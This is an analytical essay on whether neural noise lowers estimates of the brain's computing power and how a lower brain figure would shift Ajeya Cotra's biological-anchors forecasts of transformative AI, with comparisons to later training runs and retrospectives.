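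Populations of neurons are a harder case, because averaging across cells can recover detail that noise obscures in each one. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear, although a spike lasts about a millisecond. If each incoming spike had an independent random timing error of 100 microseconds, the average of 100 spikes would be accurate to 10 microseconds. A simulation with 100-microsecond time steps, chosen to match the noise in single spikes, might therefore be too coarse.

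That clock would work only if the model kept the noise. Without jitter, a group of spikes that should arrive 10 microseconds late will usually land on the same tick as a group that arrives on time, so the difference is lost. With jitter of about one tick, the spikes spread over several ticks, and a delay of 10 microseconds moves about a tenth of them to the next tick, which shifts their average time by the right amount. Engineers add noise, called dither, to sound recordings and images for the same reason. The argument from noise therefore still holds in a modified form, in which a model may drop the fine detail if it replaces it with randomness.

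Random rounding can also help a model learn when it stores the strengths of synapses imprecisely. Suppose a model stores strength in whole steps, and each experience should strengthen a synapse by a tenth of a step. Ordinary rounding cancels every change. If the model rounds up at random one time in ten, 100 experiences add 10 steps on average, as they should. Suyog Gupta and colleagues used this method, called stochastic rounding, to train artificial neural networks with 16-bit numbers and lost little or no accuracy (*Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*, 2015).

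Noise can even reveal signals that a noiseless cell would miss. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage reaches 10 millivolts above rest, and a weak signal varies the voltage between 2 and 8 millivolts above rest. Without noise, the neuron never fires. Adding random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts puts the voltage above the threshold 16% of the time at the signal's peak and 0.003% of the time at its trough, so the spikes follow the signal. With fluctuations of 20 millivolts, the figures are 46% and 34%, and the signal is nearly lost again. This effect, in which a moderate amount of noise makes a weak signal easier to detect, is called stochastic resonance.

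A model without any noise could therefore perform worse than the brain. But adding noise takes little compute. If drawing a random number takes 10 FLOPs and the model draws one for every spike that arrives at a synapse, the noise adds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. The model needs to reproduce only the statistics of the noise, not the molecules that cause it.

### Precision and the number of operations

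The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from limited precision to a limited number of FLOP/s. Precision determines how many bits each operation has to handle, but not how many operations a task takes.

Carlsmith raises this problem when he discusses a closely related argument. Several experts told him that neurons probably do something fairly simple because they receive and send so few bits. His counterexample is RSA-240, a product of two primes that is about 800 bits long. Finding the primes took about 900 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), or roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles at the speed he gives. By his rough estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, so 800 bits would arrive in less than a tenth of a second.

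Limited precision implies an upper bound on computation, but the bound is too high to be useful. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions that turn n bits into a single yes or no need a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n switches. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁸ switches. A forecaster who knows only how many bits enter and leave a neuron therefore cannot rule out an enormous amount of computation in between.

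The RSA example is a little unfair to the experts. If noise flips one bit of the number, its prime factors change completely, so a neuron with noisy inputs could not do this kind of work unless something corrected the errors. Tasks that tolerate noise may well be easier in general. Carlsmith suspects the experts have a point, and he invites others to state the argument explicitly and quantify it.

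In theory, a small network of idealised neurons with unlimited precision can have unlimited memory, because it can store any amount of information in the digits of a single number. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. This strongly supports the idea that infinitely fine detail is useless. But a pocket calculator and a supercomputer are both finite automata, and the theorem doesn't cover how many operations the machine performs each second, so it yields no figure in FLOP/s.

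Precisely predicting when a single neuron will fire can take a lot of computing power. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial neural network to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which by Carlsmith's count perform about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, far above Carlsmith's range. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor channel, the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

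Noise is one reason to distrust this figure. The simulated cell was based on a 2011 model by Etay Hay and colleagues, which describes ion channels with deterministic equations and so has no channel noise. The network had to learn exact spike times that a real neuron might not repeat, and it may have needed some of its size to do so. A fairer test would simulate a cell whose channels open and close at random, and train the network to predict only the probability of a spike.

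A better-designed network has already lowered the estimate of the brain's computing power without assuming anything about noise. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2024) matched the same simulated cell using fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the earlier network had millions. If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the estimate for the whole brain falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The target was the same and equally precise, so this thousandfold reduction came entirely from a better choice of model.

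### Redundancy

Noise is a different and more promising reason for low estimates. If the brain repeats its signals to overcome noise, a computer with reliable parts can skip the repetition. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested this to Carlsmith, saying that synapses, unlike silicon, are noisy, and that the brain probably uses many neurons to represent the same variable because one neuron cannot do so reliably.

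In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann calculated how much repetition a circuit needs to work reliably when its parts are unreliable. He replaced each single wire in a logic circuit with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and added stages that push each bundle back towards agreement. If parts fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires would still malfunction nearly 3% of the time, while a bundle of 10,000 would malfunction less than twice in ten billion operations.

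Von Neumann's result also counts against a noise bound. It means a large enough system of unreliable parts can carry out long, exact calculations, so noise in the parts does not by itself limit what the whole can compute.

Redundancy could reduce the computation needed by much less than it reduces the number of connections. Suppose that the brain uses 100 neurons for every variable, and that each of its 10¹¹ neurons has 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁵. A computer model then needs only 10⁹ variables. If the neurons in each group all receive input from the same groups, a neuron's 10,000 synapses come from just 100 groups, and the model has 10⁹ × 100, or 10¹¹, connections, a ten-thousandth of the number of synapses. However, 100 neurons that each fire once a second produce 100 spikes a second, so the model has to update each variable about that often. With one multiplication and one addition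 per connection at each update, the total is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model of every neuron would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per arriving spike, so redundancy reduces the computation by a factor of 50.

Nobody knows whether the brain is that redundant. Carlsmith cites research suggesting that about 10 variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. But laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may not need many variables. In *High-Dimensional Geometry of Population Responses in Visual Cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues showed mice thousands of natural images, and the neurons' activity varied in a great many independent ways. Neurons that look redundant in one task may carry different information in another, and a model that merged them would lose that information. Carlsmith thought that averaging over groups of neurons could lower his estimate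 substantially, and he put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

### The energy ceiling

Physics offers a ceiling that does come with a number. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg arrived at 1.6 × 10²² in 2016 because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives. Neither figure depends on how noisy neurons are.

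Landauer's principle limits bit erasures, so the limit in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP on two 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, which would reduce the ceiling to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but the brain need not work like an ordinary computer. In principle, a machine that keeps enough information to run each step backwards can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. If the brain worked this way, Landauer's principle would put no useful limit on the number of operations it could do.

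Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain computes that efficiently, partly because of noise. The physicist Jared Kaplan argued that a system has to waste energy to make its signals large enough to stand out from noise. The brain does waste a lot by this standard, since a single cortical spike releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain uses at least 10 molecules of ATP, its main fuel, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so this would lower the ceiling to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is still 200 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

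## How much the brain estimate matters to AI forecasts

Ajeya Cotra used her colleague Carlsmith's brain-compute estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as the starting point for her forecast of advanced AI, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method compares the training compute that developers can afford with quantities taken from biology, which she calls anchors. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model, as distinct from the FLOP/s needed to run it.

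### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which she raises to 10¹⁶ on the assumption that AI software is somewhat less efficient than what evolution produced. The evidence for this factor of ten is thin. It consists of a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, which found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and a rough comparison of AI models with animals. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 walk-through of the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions that she pairs a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee, and admits that he has no idea what it means for the two to be equally impressive.

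For the anchors that carry most of the weight, she then calculates

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOPs the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α horizons of experience, and Cotra puts α at about 0.8.

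She works through the example of a model, larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, that learns new video games as fast as a person. It runs at 10¹¹ FLOPs per subjective second, has 3 × 10⁹ parameters and learns over a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ horizons, for a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices that would have cost $200 million.

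A transformative model would be far larger, with around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and nobody knows which horizon it would need. Seconds may be enough if the model mostly needs to learn to predict the next word, but the horizon could be years if it must acquire an ability that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning new skills quickly. Cotra therefore uses three versions of this "neural network" anchor, alongside three other anchors.

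| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes in growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution: what all animal brains have ever computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

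The last 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The requirements all assume the algorithms of 2020.

The lifetime anchor scales directly with the brain estimate. In the neural-network anchors the estimate counts nearly twice, because a larger model needs more computation for each second of training and also needs more seconds. The genome anchor uses the estimate only for the computation needed to run the model, since the number of parameters comes from the 750 million bytes in human DNA.

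Cotra calculates the evolution anchor without an estimate for the human brain, multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, a figure for a nematode worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of this calculation, including that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. A general argument about noisy synapses would lower the worm figure too, but one that depends on how human brains average over large populations of neurons would not.

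The distributions around the medians are very wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty is the horizon length, which could be anywhere from one second to about 32 years.

The final step is to find the year in which a developer could afford the training run. Cotra assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. On these assumptions, a developer in 2040 could spend about $180 billion and buy 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithms 256 times better than those of 2020 would bring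 effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gain, to about 10³³ FLOP, still short of the 3 × 10³⁴ required for a nine-hour horizon.

The full model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040.

### The lifetime calculation

The lifetime anchor begins with a single multiplication. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity, so the brain performs

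10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

along the way. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10²³, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022, with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its data is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure. Larger runs may well exist, because estimates for recent models are uncertain and developers do not always disclose what they used, as Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, warns. Developers have also found other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting compute into improving the reasoning of models they have already trained, which for a time brought similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

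PaLM did not transform the world, so if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right for the brain, matching a lifetime's computation was not enough to do so with the methods of 2022. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime's computation is only 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 also exceeds. But these comparisons don't test the brain figure itself, because developers use compute so differently from the brain. GPT-3 was a much smaller system than the brain, with much more experience. It used on the order of 10²³ FLOP to read what would take a person about 100 lifetimes. That is around 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the brain.

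Cotra expected this problem and moved the median for the lifetime anchor up a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI models need so much more data than people do. She then lowered the probability of any amount of compute that developers could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. That raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's training used less raw compute than either figure, but if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, it was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms.

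### What a lower brain figure would change

Suppose that an argument from noise convinced forecasters to cut the brain figure a hundredfold. If training compute falls in proportion, the date at which it becomes affordable moves forward by

2 / log₁₀(g) years,

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. This applies to the lifetime and genome anchors. In the neural-network anchors the number of parameters falls a hundredfold too, so training compute falls by 100^1.8, or about 4,000, and the 2 in the formula becomes 3.6. The exponent matters a little here. Cotra herself rounds the effect up, saying that one order of magnitude in the size of the model moves training compute by about two. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports later support for her assumption that compute rises as a power of model size, with a similar exponent for models that learn by trial and error.

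| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lifetime and genome anchors | Neural-network anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years earlier | 9.0 years earlier |
| 3.6-fold | 3.6 years earlier | 6.5 years earlier |
| 10.7-fold | 1.9 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier |

The two higher growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, both assumed a rate of 3.6, and that the rate since estimated from real data is 10.7. The rate of 2.5 comes from multiplying together Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, so it is the best guide to how a lower brain figure would have changed her original forecast.

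If the evolution anchor does not move, the weighted average shift across the anchors is 5.3 years at 3.6-fold growth and 2.8 years at 10.7-fold growth. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate therefore shifts the forecast by a few years, and by less if AI progresses faster.

These sums hold every other input fixed, including the tenfold penalty for AI software, but a lower brain estimate would probably raise that penalty. Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, explains the method in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He describes GPT-3 as slightly smaller than a mouse brain and 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a human brain. With brain figures a hundred times lower, GPT-3 would have been within a factor of ten of a human brain. Yet Cotra judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language. A forecaster who accepted the lower figure would have to conclude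 that AI software was further behind the brain than Cotra had assumed. Raising the penalty to reflect this would cancel some of the effect of the lower brain estimate.

The cut would also mean that developers have already reached some of the anchors. The median for a 32-second horizon would fall from 10³¹ to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is five times Grok 4's raw compute but well below its effective compute in 2020 terms. The lifetime median would fall below even Grok 4's raw compute. By Cotra's reasoning about compute that developers can already afford, those anchors should then lose weight to anchors with higher requirements, which would push the forecast later again.

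### Why the forecast was too late

Alexander thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked, including that progress would come from larger training runs and would be smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Her median date still looks about twenty years too late, which he blames mainly on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while a later estimate was 200%, or a threefold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the forecast 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute and the later estimate of 10.7-fold. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecasters left out. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

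Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. That adjustment was a mistake in hindsight, but even the unadjusted trend is only about a 1.7-fold efficiency gain a year. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks up to ten times slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, and matching an old image classifier is an easy task.

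The earlier *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's training requirements, and so her brain figure, but replaced her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. These changes moved the median forecast from 2050 to about 2090, a far larger shift than any in the table above, and in the wrong direction.

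But Alexander goes too far when he suggests that the choice of anchor hardly matters next to exponential growth. The medians for the shortest and longest horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 12.6 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. He drew his numbers from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, where the compute requirement seems to matter more than he allows. The report card appears to be *Takeoff speeds update*, which starts from the model's original date of 2040 for full automation of the economy and changes two inputs. Raising growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year brings the date forward to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, with growth unchanged, brings it forward to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, or an average of 2030 across several scenarios.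 The lower requirement had a slightly larger effect than the faster growth, but a noise argument would have to lower the training compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude to match it.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected forecasts based on the brain's computation in a 2021 essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to when engineers will build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison of brains with computers in 1988 to forecast human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. Yudkowsky expected it to come from methods that nobody yet knew, to which Cotra's parameters would not apply. In his walk-through, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon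 travels through space and predicts spaceflight for the year when ships are as large as the moon.

Karnofsky replied that the method estimates the latest date by which transformative AI should arrive, not the exact date. If brute-force training of a brain-sized model would work, transformative AI should arrive by about the time someone can afford it, and a cheaper method would only bring it sooner. Cotra's report makes the same point, although she treats her median as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, could cause delays. On this reading, Moravec's forecast was respectable, and Karnofsky thought it better than the usual assumption of the time that such AI was too remote to think about.

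Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether the brute-force route works at all. Yudkowsky doubted it, and guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. If so, the amount of computation that route calls for puts no bound on when AI will arrive. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing methods was a strong contender. His view has held up better on this point, since models have improved well beyond GPT-4 without a change of paradigm. Alexander counts only one notable break since 2020, when models that use more computation on each answer appeared around 2024, and he does not think it large enough to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date. He expected AI well before Cotra's median, because he thought that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first.

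### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecasts no longer start from the brain. *Takeoff speeds update* bases its compute requirement on what AI can already do. It supposes that the systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then estimates how much more compute it would take to automate all of them. Other forecasters extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team expects AI to seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take a person somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. He says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

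Ahuja and Schmidt anticipated this change in 2023, writing that biological anchors mattered less than they had two years earlier because forecasters could now extrapolate from AI itself. Davidson's model still uses some biology. One of its seven clues to how much extra compute separates partial from full automation is the way animals' behaviour changes with brain size. This clue depends only on the ratios between brains, so a noise argument that lowered the compute estimate for every species by the same factor would not affect it.
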